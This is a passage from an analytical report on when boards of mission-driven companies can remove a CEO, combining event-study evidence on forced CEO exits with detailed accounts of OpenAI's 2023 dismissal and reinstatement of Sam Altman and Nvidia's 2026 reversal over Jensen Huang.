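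Fried and Reiter describe directors who overestimate their power, and the amoral drift argument explains who holds the power that those directors lack. The same board can fit both descriptions if it dismisses a CEO and then gives in to the staff within days. But Fried and Reiter's argument suggests that some mission boards will fire a CEO recklessly, while amoral drift suggests that most will never try. The hospital and foundation studies fit drift better, because boards without investors in those studies seldom seem to remove a CEO over anything except money.

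### How much three companies can show

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that fit their definition: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. By spring 2026 these had operated with guardians for roughly 25, seven and three years. Two collapses in those 35 company-years is a rate of about 6% a year, but if collapses happen at random and at a constant rate, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 21%. Only one of the two collapses involved a board dismissing a CEO.

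The definition also affects the result. It leaves out Bosch and Patagonia, which have mission owners but no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling trust or foundation depends on the company's profits. Fried and Reiter have good reason to exclude these companies, since they study sharp conflicts between mission and money. But the exclusions remove most of the long-lived successes, so the remaining cases are better evidence about severe conflict than about self-appointed boards in general.

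OpenAI is a disputed example. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had reasons other than safety for firing Altman. The claim that investors suffered is weak, because OpenAI's valuation nearly tripled within about a year. Investors faced a serious risk of ruin for a few days but avoided it. Nobody knows whether the firing made OpenAI less safe, because nobody knows what the company would have done if the board had never acted.

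Ben & Jerry's fits the argument better, though not perfectly. Zinger got permanent rights but not the English trademarks, so the directors partly succeeded in separating the brand from the settlements. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that a boycott fell outside the company's historical mission, which its charter describes as "nonpartisan". If they are right, the directors stretched their mandate to cover a cause of their own, whereas directors who removed an AI company's head over safety would be acting on their mandate's central purpose.

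Fried has disclosed serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but not which dispute or for which side. This is a reason to be careful with the paper's more contestable judgments, such as how much of Unilever's losses to blame on the board, but not to dismiss its argument. The main events are on the public record.

A bigger problem is that quiet successes leave no public record. The dispute over the Waterbury factory is public only because the board described it in a lawsuit 14 years later. If the two sides had never fallen out over Israel, outsiders might still think that the board had handled only routine business in 2008, such as approving ice cream flavors. Outsiders also wouldn't know if a mission board had persuaded a CEO to delay a risky product or leave on friendly terms, or if it had seen a danger and done nothing.

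## How investors react, and what happens to the directors

When a listed company dismisses its CEO, the share price shows within minutes how investors react, even though outsiders may never learn the board's reasons. Directors who answer to shareholders know this, and so does a CEO deciding whether to fight the dismissal.

### Measuring the reaction

Economists measure the reaction with an event study, which compares the share price after an announcement with where it would probably have been without the news. They start with ordinary trading days before the announcement and estimate how the company's shares usually move with the market:

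expected return = a + b × market return.

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. For example, in *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance*, Huson, Malatesta and Parrino (2002) estimated a and b from the period between 300 and 50 trading days before each announcement, which keeps most last-minute rumors out of the estimate. They then added up the abnormal returns for the day of the announcement and the day before.

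Suppose a is 0.05% and b is 1.5. On the day a company announces a dismissal, the market rises 1%, so the company's shares should rise 1.55%. They fall 2% instead, an abnormal return of −3.55%. The next day the market falls 0.4%, so the shares should fall 0.55%. They fall only 0.25%, an abnormal return of +0.30%. The abnormal returns for the two days add up to −3.25%. If the company was worth $100 billion, investors think the news made it worth about $3.25 billion less.

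One company's share price reaction proves little. *Does Firing a CEO Pay Off?* (Alexandridis, Doukas and Mavis, 2019) reports that Hewlett-Packard's shares jumped 6.9% on the news of Carly Fiorina's exit in 2005, but that figure includes whatever the market did that day. Share prices also move a lot for no obvious reason. In the sample from *The Impact of CEO Turnover on Equity Volatility* (Clayton, Hartzell and Rosenberg, 2003), companies that later forced out their CEO had an annual volatility of about 33%, or roughly 2% on an ordinary day. Researchers therefore average over many announcements, so that the unrelated movements mostly cancel out.

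### Good news and bad news at once

Share prices rise only slightly, on average, on news of a CEO change. Clayton and colleagues cite a review of ten studies in which shares typically gained 0.25% to 0.5%, counting changes of any kind. Huson and colleagues found an average gain of 0.34% across 1,302 changes at large US companies, only about a sixth of which were forced.

Studies of forced exits alone find less favorable reactions. Farah and Li (2021), in *CEO Turnovers*, studied 181 forced exits at S&P 1500 companies between 2003 and 2012. Abnormal returns averaged +0.6% over three days and −0.3% over five, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. John, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Voluntary or Forced CEO Turnover?*, found that investors tend to react negatively to forced exits, particularly at companies whose insiders know much more than investors do. In an earlier version, they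 found no link between this knowledge gap and investors' reaction when the CEO left voluntarily.

The results differ partly because a dismissal can give investors two pieces of news. They learn that the board is replacing the CEO, which may improve the company (the real effect). They may also learn that the company is in worse shape than they thought (the information effect). If the change of CEO adds 4% to the company's value but the dismissal reveals problems that reduce it by 5%, the shares fall about 1%, even though shareholders are better off than if the board had kept the old CEO.

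When a company is already in obvious distress, a management change should reveal little further bad news. Bonnier and Bruner studied such companies and found an average stock price gain of about 2.5%, which Clayton and colleagues take as a sign that the change itself can have a positive effect. But Khanna and Poulsen also studied distressed companies and found a negative reaction, so distress doesn't fully explain why the studies disagree.

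The share price also reacts only to the part of the news investors did not expect. If they already saw a 60% chance that the board would act, the announcement moves the price by only 40% of the full effect. Investors often expect a board to dismiss a failing CEO but rarely expect it to dismiss a star.

### Prior success and the stated reason

There are large differences within Farah and Li's averages. They called a CEO "outperforming" if the company's shares had beaten the market over the previous three years. They searched news reports and company statements for the reason for each dismissal, and counted phrases like "to pursue other interests" as no clear reason. They left out announcements that came with an earnings report, because the share price would have reacted to both.

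| Forced exits | Number | Abnormal return, three days | Abnormal return, five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underperforming CEO | 125 | +1.7% | +1.0% |
| Outperforming CEO | 53 | −1.9% | −3.4% |
| Stated reason: performance | 57 | +2.2% | +2.7% |
| Stated reason: misconduct, conflict or other | 54 | +0.4% | +0.4% |
| No clear reason | 70 | −0.7% | −3.2% |

Investors welcomed the dismissal of CEOs who had done badly and disliked the dismissal of those who had done well. The rows for performance and for stated reasons overlap, because a board can cite poor performance only when the CEO has performed poorly. But after Farah and Li controlled for the stated reason, the successor's origin and the size of the company, investors' reactions to the dismissal of underperforming and outperforming CEOs still differed by about four percentage points over five days.

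The row for misconduct, conflict and other reasons is the most relevant to a safety-motivated removal. These boards gave a reason unrelated to results, and on average investors hardly reacted. So a board can avoid a fall in the share price without claiming that the CEO failed commercially, though it does seem to need a reason that outsiders can understand. Matt Hersel, who led a study of companies that fired executives after accounting scandals, similarly told Fortune (2023) that no single response protects the share price best and that a coherent response matters most.

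Farah and Li found that investors reacted better over three days when the new CEO came from outside the company. Huson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which shares rose after forced exits if an outsider took over and fell if an insider did. One explanation is that an outsider is a more convincing sign of change. That helps at a failing company, but investors in a booming one may not want change. In 49% of the forced exits Farah and Li studied, the company had no permanent replacement ready.

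A dismissal can also make people outside the stock market think less of the company. *Unmet expectations*, a paper in the *Strategic Management Journal*, reports that dismissals significantly damage a company's reputation even after accounting for its financial performance. The damage is greater if the CEO had won awards, received a lot of media coverage or led a company that was doing well. The heads of leading AI companies often fit all three descriptions.

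### Two years of uncertainty

After the first few days, investors still have to work out what the new CEO will do and how good they are, so share prices swing more than before. Clayton and colleagues compared 872 CEO changes between 1979 and 1995 with similar companies that kept their CEO. In the year after a forced exit, volatility was 17% to 24% higher than it had been two years before the change. After a voluntary exit with an inside successor, the most common kind of change, it was only 2% to 10% higher. The increases lasted about two years, and the version published in 2005 also describes them as long-lived.

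After a forced exit, stock volatility rose about as much with an inside successor as with an outside one. Clayton and colleagues suggest that investors expect a new strategy after a firing, so they learn little from an insider's record under the old one. The effect also seems to have grown. For forced exits with an outside successor, volatility rose 19% in the early part of their sample and 31% in the latest part.

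Volatility makes a company's stock less attractive as pay for employees or as currency for buying other companies. It can also raise the return that investors demand. Clayton and colleagues calculate that if even a quarter of the volatility affects that return, a forced exit would add one to two percentage points to what a new project must earn. This would affect a company that needs tens of billions of dollars for data centers more than most.

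### Do dismissals pay off?

Companies usually do better after a forced exit, but many would have improved anyway. Boards tend to fire CEOs after terrible years, which are partly bad luck, and bad luck doesn't usually last. In the extreme case, known as the scapegoat hypothesis, all CEOs are equally good and boards fire the unlucky ones to keep the others working hard. Results would then improve after a firing even though the new CEO was no better than the old one.

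Huson and colleagues tested this by matching each company with others, usually in the same industry, that had similar results in the year before the change. They measured operating income as a percentage of assets. From the year before a forced exit to the third year after it, that figure rose by 1.3 percentage points more than at the matched companies. For a company with $10 billion in assets, that is an extra $130 million a year. The new CEOs seem to have been better, on average. However, the median gain was not distinguishable from zero, which suggests that large improvements at a minority of companies pulled the average up. The gain after voluntary exits was 0.9 points, which was not reliably different from the gain after forced exits.

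They also found that the companies whose shares reacted best to the announcement later improved the most. Investors' first reaction is therefore a reasonable forecast of profits.

In the published version (2004), Huson and colleagues report larger improvements where institutional investors held more of the stock, outsiders dominated the board, or the new CEO came from outside the company. In the 2002 draft, only the link with institutional investors was statistically significant in all the main regressions, and even that link was less clear in some of the simpler comparisons.

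Alexandridis and colleagues conclude that firing a CEO is worthwhile. They studied 226 forced exits of CEOs who had made sizeable acquisitions. Their companies' shares fell by an average of 0.88% when these CEOs announced a deal, but rose by 1.59% when their successors did. The successors' deals were also better than the average CEO's, so the improvement is unlikely to be just a return to normal luck. Only 110 of the 226 successors bought another company within five years, but the others also seem to have invested more efficiently than the CEOs they replaced.

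That conclusion applies to CEOs who did badly. Farah and Li followed companies for three years after a forced exit. Those that had fired an underperforming CEO beat the market, while those that had fired an outperforming one trailed it. They suspect that many of the successful CEOs were fired because of internal conflict rather than concern about future results.

Ertugrul and Krishnan (2011), in *Can CEO dismissals be proactive?*, found that 49% of companies that dismissed their CEO between 1996 and 2008 had not lagged their industry beforehand. Earlier estimates suggested one in six. The share is probably higher here because the study included companies that had only kept up with their industry. Profits at these companies dipped around the time of the dismissal and recovered immediately afterwards. Some of the dismissals followed scandals. Others seem to have been attempts to remove a weak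 CEO before the company's results suffered, and these early dismissals were more common where directors owned more stock, as Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model predicts.

The two studies use different cutoffs between good and bad results, so both may be right. A company can benefit when its board replaces a mediocre CEO early, but it probably gives up some profit when the board replaces a very successful one. A mission board may consider that loss worthwhile, but it shouldn't expect later results to prove the decision right.

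### What directors lose

In *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation*, von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2023) found that shareholders are not grateful to directors who fire a bad CEO, even though they may benefit from the firing. This is hard to test at the company that fired its CEO, because shareholders there may be angry about the results. The researchers therefore looked at how shareholders voted on the company's outside directors at other companies where they also sat on the board. They compared 607 re-elections of directors who had been involved in one of 206 forced exits with about 88,000 re-elections of other directors.

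After a forced exit, the share of votes withheld from the directors or cast against them rose by 1.2 percentage points. The average is 6.1%, so this is a relative increase of nearly 20% and would take a typical director to about 7.3%. Almost no directors lose their seats over an increase of that size, but it was larger than the increase for directors of a company that had to correct its accounts (0.5 points) or faced a shareholder lawsuit (0.9), and about half as large as for directors of one that went bankrupt (2.4). The chance that shareholders would withhold at least 15% of votes, which is unusual enough to embarrass a director, rose from about 8% to 12%.

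Shareholders seem to punish directors for acting late. The penalty appeared only when the dismissal followed poor results, and only when it came between the CEO's third and thirteenth years, by which time a good board should have noticed a bad choice. It fell on directors who had joined under the dismissed CEO and on members of the nominating and pay committees. It was about twice as large if the company did not name a full successor when it dismissed the CEO. Intel named only two interim co-CEOs when it told its CEO, Pat Gelsinger, to retire or face removal.

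The lost support did not return within three years, according to a 2025 summary of the research. Directors involved in a forced exit were also more likely to stop serving on boards altogether. Those who kept serving tended to lose seats, mainly at the company that had dismissed its CEO, and to replace them with seats at smaller, less prestigious companies. No group of directors improved its reputation through a dismissal.

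Von Meyerinck and colleagues also compared these directors with directors of companies that were just as likely to fire their CEO, judging by their results and other features, but had not. The directors who had fired their CEO lost more support. A director who cares only about the next election therefore has a reason to keep a failing CEO and hope for better luck. The lost support is part of k, the private cost that makes boards slow to act, and directors face it even when shareholders would welcome the dismissal.

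Shareholders did not measurably punish directors for dismissals unrelated to results, which is mildly encouraging for a safety-motivated removal. But only about 60 of the 607 re-elections involved such a dismissal, too few to rule out a penalty of ordinary size. Those dismissals probably included scandals that any shareholder could understand. Directors also face the penalty in votes at other listed companies, especially those where the same large institutions own stock, so it would not affect a trustee who sits on no other board.

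### Removing a successful leader over safety

Most of these averages come from companies in trouble. In Farah and Li's sample, 70% of the CEOs whose record they could classify had lagged the market, and von Meyerinck and colleagues attribute 88% of the forced exits in their sample to poor results. A board that removes a successful head of an AI company over safety should expect investors to react worse than the averages suggest.

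Suppose a listed AI company worth $500 billion has beaten the market for years. Its board unexpectedly dismisses the CEO, says it has lost confidence in the CEO's approach to safety, and can't publish the evidence because it contains trade secrets. Investors lose a leader they admired and can't tell whether the board found a real danger or acted because of a power struggle. Insiders at an AI company also know far more than investors about what its systems can do, and John and colleagues found the worst reactions at companies with this kind of information gap.

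If the company's value fell by 3.4%, Farah and Li's average for outperforming CEOs, its shareholders would lose $17 billion. That average includes some CEOs whose departures the board explained, so the loss would probably be larger if the board removed a successful CEO for a reason investors couldn't verify. It could be much larger if investors expected leading researchers to follow the CEO out. If the board could point to a documented lie, the reaction might be closer to the +0.4% for misconduct and other stated reasons.

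A fall in the share price would not show that the board was wrong. Investors will value the shares less if they believe the warning, because they hadn't known about the risk of an accident, and also if they don't, because they will think the company has lost a good CEO. Either way, the price doesn't include the harm that the removal may prevent outside the company. But directors will see the loss on the first day and may never know whether they prevented an accident.

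### When there is no share price

A private AI company has no daily share price, so nobody can calculate an abnormal return. Its value is visible only when someone buys its shares, either in a funding round or when employees sell some of their stock. After a dismissal, investors may delay the next round, offer a lower price or make the money conditional on the CEO's return. A planned employee share sale may collapse. Suppliers of chips and computing power may ask for payment in advance if they doubt the company will survive.

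Investors in a private company can react to a dismissal by refusing to put in more money, which is harder to measure than a fall in share price but can do more damage. When shareholders in a listed company dislike a dismissal, they sell to someone else at a lower price, and the company still has the same amount of cash. A private company that spends $1 billion a month more than it earns and has $6 billion in the bank will run out of money in six months without new investment, so its investors can punish the directors without waiting for an election.

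Private investors are also few enough to act together. A large listed company has thousands of shareholders, most of whom learn about a dismissal from the news, but a private company's main backers can call the directors that evening, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Employees who hold stock have as much reason to call, and they can threaten to leave. The board of a private AI company may therefore face little public judgment on the first day but far more pressure by the end of the week.

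## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors had a stronger formal position than almost any board described so far. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company, and as Fried and Reiter explain, the nonprofit's directors were also its only legal members, so nobody else could elect or remove them. Every investor had received a statement that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The directors dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman, but had to take him back within five days.

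### November 17 to 22, 2023

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Removal did not seem feasible to him until several directors left and most of those who remained were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. At the request of the three outside directors, Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because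 he worried it might leak. He believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

According to Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document on Thursday, November 16, dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim CEO. Directors normally need unanimous consent to act without a meeting. But as the nonprofit's members, these four could probably remove the other two from the board first and then act unanimously.

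The board told Altman of his dismissal on a video call at noon on Friday, November 17. Microsoft, which held 49% of OpenAI's for-profit arm, had only a few minutes' notice. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as president, according to the website Neuron Makers. Giles (2023) reported in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* that Brockman resigned within hours.

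Microsoft publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI under Murati, but privately pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also pressed for his return, while OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which OpenAI's rival Anthropic would take over its leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

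On Sunday, November 19, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, and told staff that it stood by its decision. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and its CEO, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee.

By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned, and the count later passed 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

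The two sides settled on Wednesday, November 22. Altman returned as CEO but did not rejoin the board until March 2024. D'Angelo stayed as a director and two new directors joined him, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman was still CEO three years later.

### Lack of candor or concern about safety

In its announcement, the board accused Altman of a lack of candor that made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it gave no example. In a statement that Sunday, it added that his "lack of transparency" had kept it from supervising the company as its mandate required.

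The new board set up a committee of two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the review found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, rather than concerns about AI safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, in March 2024. According to that summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not make his removal necessary.

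Former directors have linked the dismissal more closely to safety. Toner testified that the cause was a pattern of behavior rather than a single act, including problems with "honesty and candor", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and concluded from the board's general lack of information that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company. She had already made the point about ChatGPT in an interview covered by Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. McCauley cited a model launch when testifying about OpenAI backtracking on safety, according to Particle.news' *Ex-CTO Challenges Altman’s Candor*.

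The most specific sworn evidence comes from Murati, whose recorded testimony the court heard in May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. Altman's claim was incorrect, and when a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

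Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode. In one section, he wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, thought of sending the model GPT-4 Turbo to the safety board. Sutskever had heard this from Murati and did not check it with Kwon. By the time of his deposition, Sutskever realized that in 2023 he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed the review, and he still didn't know whether it had taken place.

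Fried and Reiter also think safety apparently played a part, but much of the evidence is about ordinary management. The memo accused Altman of setting executives against one another, and Murati called her own concerns "completely management related".

The review and the former directors disagree less than they seem to. A CEO who falsely says that lawyers have excused a model from a safety review damages trust and makes safety harder to oversee. Directors can dismiss the CEO for that without believing that any particular product is dangerous. So the dismissal was probably motivated partly by safety, because the directors thought Altman was keeping them from overseeing the company. But nobody has shown that they would have dismissed him for a lack of candor about safety alone, or that they would have kept him if he had been candid about safety but not about other matters.

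Almost every witness had something at stake. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that could compete with OpenAI. Sutskever also still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that she worried most that the investigators had not told the public what really happened. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Musk owned a rival AI company and wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The review had a different weakness, because the deal that brought Altman back also created the board that commissioned it. Sutskever, however, said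 he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

### Why the board could not hold out

OpenAI's employees had a large financial reason to want the crisis over. When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI was preparing a sale of employees' stock, led by Thrive Capital, that went ahead the following February. If the company had collapsed, the employees would have had nothing to sell, whether or not the board's complaints about Altman were true.

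Nobody knows how many employees signed the letter mainly for this reason. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own stock. In the letter, employees complained that the board's process had undermined the company and its mission, and many may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at having no explanation.

Microsoft's job offer made employees' threat to leave believable. A researcher who resigns in protest usually has to find another job and leave a team behind. At OpenAI, almost the whole team could move together, under the same leaders, to a company that could pay them. Fortune (2023) reported that some employees had already left.

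The offer also weakened the safety case for removing Altman at all. In the dismissal rule, H is the expected harm to outsiders that a change of CEO would prevent. If a fraction f of that harm would simply follow the CEO to another company, the directors should dismiss only when

λ(1 − f)H ≥ aₜ + r + k.

In the earlier example of a successful CEO and a board with no private costs, the smallest λ that led to dismissal was 0.20. If 80% of the danger would follow the CEO to a new employer, dismissal prevents only $60 million of harm a year instead of $300 million, and the λ needed for dismissal rises to 1.02. For OpenAI's directors, f may have been close to 1, because Altman would have been building AI at Microsoft with most of the same people, outside the OpenAI board's authority. Losing almost all the staff would also have made r very large.

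OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power. Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider and had committed up to $13 billion. An AI company needs a vast number of specialized chips to train new models and serve its customers, and it can't replace a supplier on that scale within days. Microsoft could have hurt OpenAI without breaking a contract, by being slow to provide extra capacity or money. No public evidence shows that it threatened to do so, but the directors had to consider the possibility. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", and called this terrifying.

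The other investors could not vote against the directors, but they could refuse to put more money into a company that was spending heavily. The directors also faced accusations of breaking their legal duties. Kwon told them that it could not be their duty to let the company die, and one director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever attributed a similar remark to Toner and said he had disagreed. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner later said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic. Legal threats like these raise k, the personal cost of a dismissal, even if a court would reject them.

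The board's choice of interim CEO made all of this worse. Murati had supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, and Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. But Murati wanted Altman to remain CEO. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification and told them she didn't want the interim job unless they could "legitimize" the decision. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which way opinion would go and didn't realize that her own support would have made the decision legitimate.

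As interim CEO, Murati spoke for OpenAI to its staff and its biggest supplier, so she could do more against the decision than an ordinary employee could. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about getting him back. One suggests that she had already rehired him and that D'Angelo knew. She told Altman she hoped Nadella could help undo Shear's appointment, and later asked Nadella to show support publicly so that OpenAI wouldn't lose researchers to Google DeepMind or Musk.

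Murati has defended this as a rescue. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of the event. She may be right about that weekend, but the risk of collapse came partly from a letter threatening mass resignation, which she was the first to sign.

### What the board had and had not prepared

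The directors had prepared for the vote much more thoroughly than for the following week.

| | Ready on November 17 | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Four of six directors | A shared commitment to hold out under pressure |
| Evidence | A 52-page memo with screenshots | Checks with the people it described |
| Public reason | A general charge of lack of candor | An example the board was willing to publish |
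| Leadership | An interim CEO | Her support for the decision, and a permanent successor |
| Staff | Secrecy, which gave Altman no time to organize | Managers ready to defend the decision |
| Microsoft | A few minutes' notice | An assurance of continued support, or another supplier |

Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. In his memo, he suggested that the directors talk to several people at OpenAI, but he did not know whether they had and did not recall discussing the idea with them. He hadn't spoken to the people behind several of the stories either, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. He also testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way, which may explain why the directors had no plan for a revolt.

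Even the board's majority was less secure than it looked. With Altman and Brockman off the board, Sutskever was one of four directors. When he changed sides on Monday, the other three still had a majority and could legally have continued. But they had lost the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, and he had also written the case against Altman. Early that morning, Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that the board was close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed the petition.

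### What might have changed the outcome

A fuller explanation would probably have helped with at least some of the staff. Murati testified that the board's process wasn't transparent and couldn't be trusted, and the employees' letter also attacked the process. In Farah and Li's study of listed companies, investors reacted worse when a board gave no clear reason for a dismissal. Shear seems to have understood this, because he promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days to find out why the board had acted.

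The board couldn't safely have published the memo as it stood. Kwon or others might have publicly contradicted the secondhand stories within hours, and the screenshots could have exposed Murati as their source without her agreement. The directors first needed to interview the people involved and find at least one statement they could prove was false. Murati's account of the safety review could have given them that proof, if she had been willing to vouch for it in November 2023 as she later did under oath.

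Consulting Microsoft or a dozen managers in advance would have been riskier, because Altman would probably have heard about it and started to organize before the directors could vote. Secrecy protected the vote but reduced support for it afterwards. Before signing, the directors could still have also asked Murati whether she would defend the decision to the staff and to Microsoft. If she had said no, they would have known that they had to find someone else or wait.

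A committed successor looks like the most useful thing the board lacked. Shear had no following at OpenAI and arrived two days into a revolt. The talks with Anthropic show that the directors were still looking for new leadership after they dismissed Altman. A respected insider who supported the decision from the start might have kept some senior researchers and could have told Microsoft that its products would be safe. Such a person may not have existed, though. Sutskever had the standing, but he changed sides within three days.

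Several things that matter for judging the board can't be known. Signing is easier than resigning, so the 700 signatures don't show how many people would have left. If only a third of the signers had gone, OpenAI would have kept more than 500 employees. Nobody can say how many of them Microsoft could have hired and put to work, or whether OpenAI would have been safer under another CEO. Murati said the problems with Altman's management continued after he came back. Sutskever left in 2024, and so did Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with him and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. They might have stayed if the board had never acted, or they might have left anyway. Sutskever said he left because he had a new vision that suited a new company better.

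### Do employees always decide?

About 91% of employees had signed the open letter by Monday, and the board gave in two days later. This made it easy to conclude, as many people did, that an AI company's staff will always decide who runs it. Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* gives Brockman's account of employees streaming out of the office, canceling Thanksgiving plans and packing into backyards to hear speeches about what to do next.

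Staff anger alone had not changed the directors' minds by Sunday night. When Altman asked whether it was time to send them the employees' letter, Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter", because they "don't care if everyone quits". The directors appointed Shear that night. Microsoft's offer, the full list of signatures and Sutskever's change of mind then came within about a day of one another, so we can't tell which was decisive, though the letter would have been a much weaker threat without a company ready to hire everyone.

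The employees did not get everything they asked for either. They had demanded that the whole board resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman was off the board for more than three months and had to accept an investigation.

Staff opinion also depends on what employees hear and from whom. In 2023 the board told them almost nothing, while most of the leaders they knew were calling for Altman's return. Once most of the company had signed the letter, adding a name carried little risk, and refusing would have made an employee stand out. The letter is therefore good evidence that employees would not accept this dismissal, but weak evidence that they would reject every dismissal.

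Employees have since used similar pressure against OpenAI's management. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Brockman, who had returned as president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI. Super PACs are US political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. By the start of October 2026, after an intense backlash, Brockman had told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes him calling the matter "so much of a distraction".

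*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reconstructs the dispute from internal messages and credits the employees with the outcome. The Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم reported in *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط* (2026) that Brockman gave way because he feared talented staff would leave for Anthropic. If so, the pressure came from a rival employer, as it had in 2023, but this time employees were opposing one of the leaders they had helped to bring back.

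That is mildly encouraging for a board that hopes to win staff support for a safety-motivated removal. Brockman gave up half of a personal donation about five weeks before the election, and kept his job. The employees who objected were not risking the value of their stock, whereas many of them could have lost a lot of money by demanding the dismissal of a successful CEO.

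## Other contested removals, reversed and lasting

In November 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, parted with its founder and took him back 12 days later. Like OpenAI's directors, Nvidia's accused a very successful leader of a lack of candor and could not make his departure last. But Nvidia's directors had no special duty to the public, and the dispute was not about dangerous AI.

### Nvidia's board reverses itself

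Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia and ran it for 33 years. According to Hanson (2026), in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*, the *New York Times* reported on October 29 that US intelligence had linked him to a businesswoman whom some officials suspected of working for China's security ministry. On November 8, Huang admitted to an affair. The board opened an investigation and said it had confidence in him. Reports of other affairs followed, including one with an executive who reported to Huang, and on November 11 the board accepted his resignation. It announced the resignation the next morning and made the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim CEO. China has dismissed the spying allegations, and no public evidence shows that Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence.

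Huang offered to come back on November 17. Hours later, the board's new chairman, Harvey Jones, told analysts that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". The next day, Jones told staff that the directors had acted over personal conduct and a "lack of candor", according to Tian (2026), in *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”*. On November 23, while the investigators they had hired were still at work, the same directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang and said they were satisfied with his candor.

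Nvidia's results gave the board no reason to part with Huang. On the day the board refused his offer, the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. Statistical records suggest that boards very rarely act against a CEO with results like that. But Huang had few votes to protect him, because he owned less than 4% of the shares and Nvidia has no control shares.

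### Whether the exit counts as forced

Jones told analysts that Huang had resigned voluntarily, but Tian writes that he stepped down under pressure from the board, and Peck (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, calls the exit an ouster. On November 11 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the board was considering removing him, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Fall as WSJ Reports Board Weighs CEO Jensen Huang’s Removal* (2026).

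Researchers could code these facts in at least three ways. Under Parrino's rules, the exit counts as voluntary unless the press reported a firing, because Huang was over 60, and a *Journal* report that directors are weighing a removal falls just short of that. Coders who read widely, as Gentry and colleagues' coders did, would probably record a dismissal for personal issues. A database that records a turnover only when the named CEO changes might not record one here.

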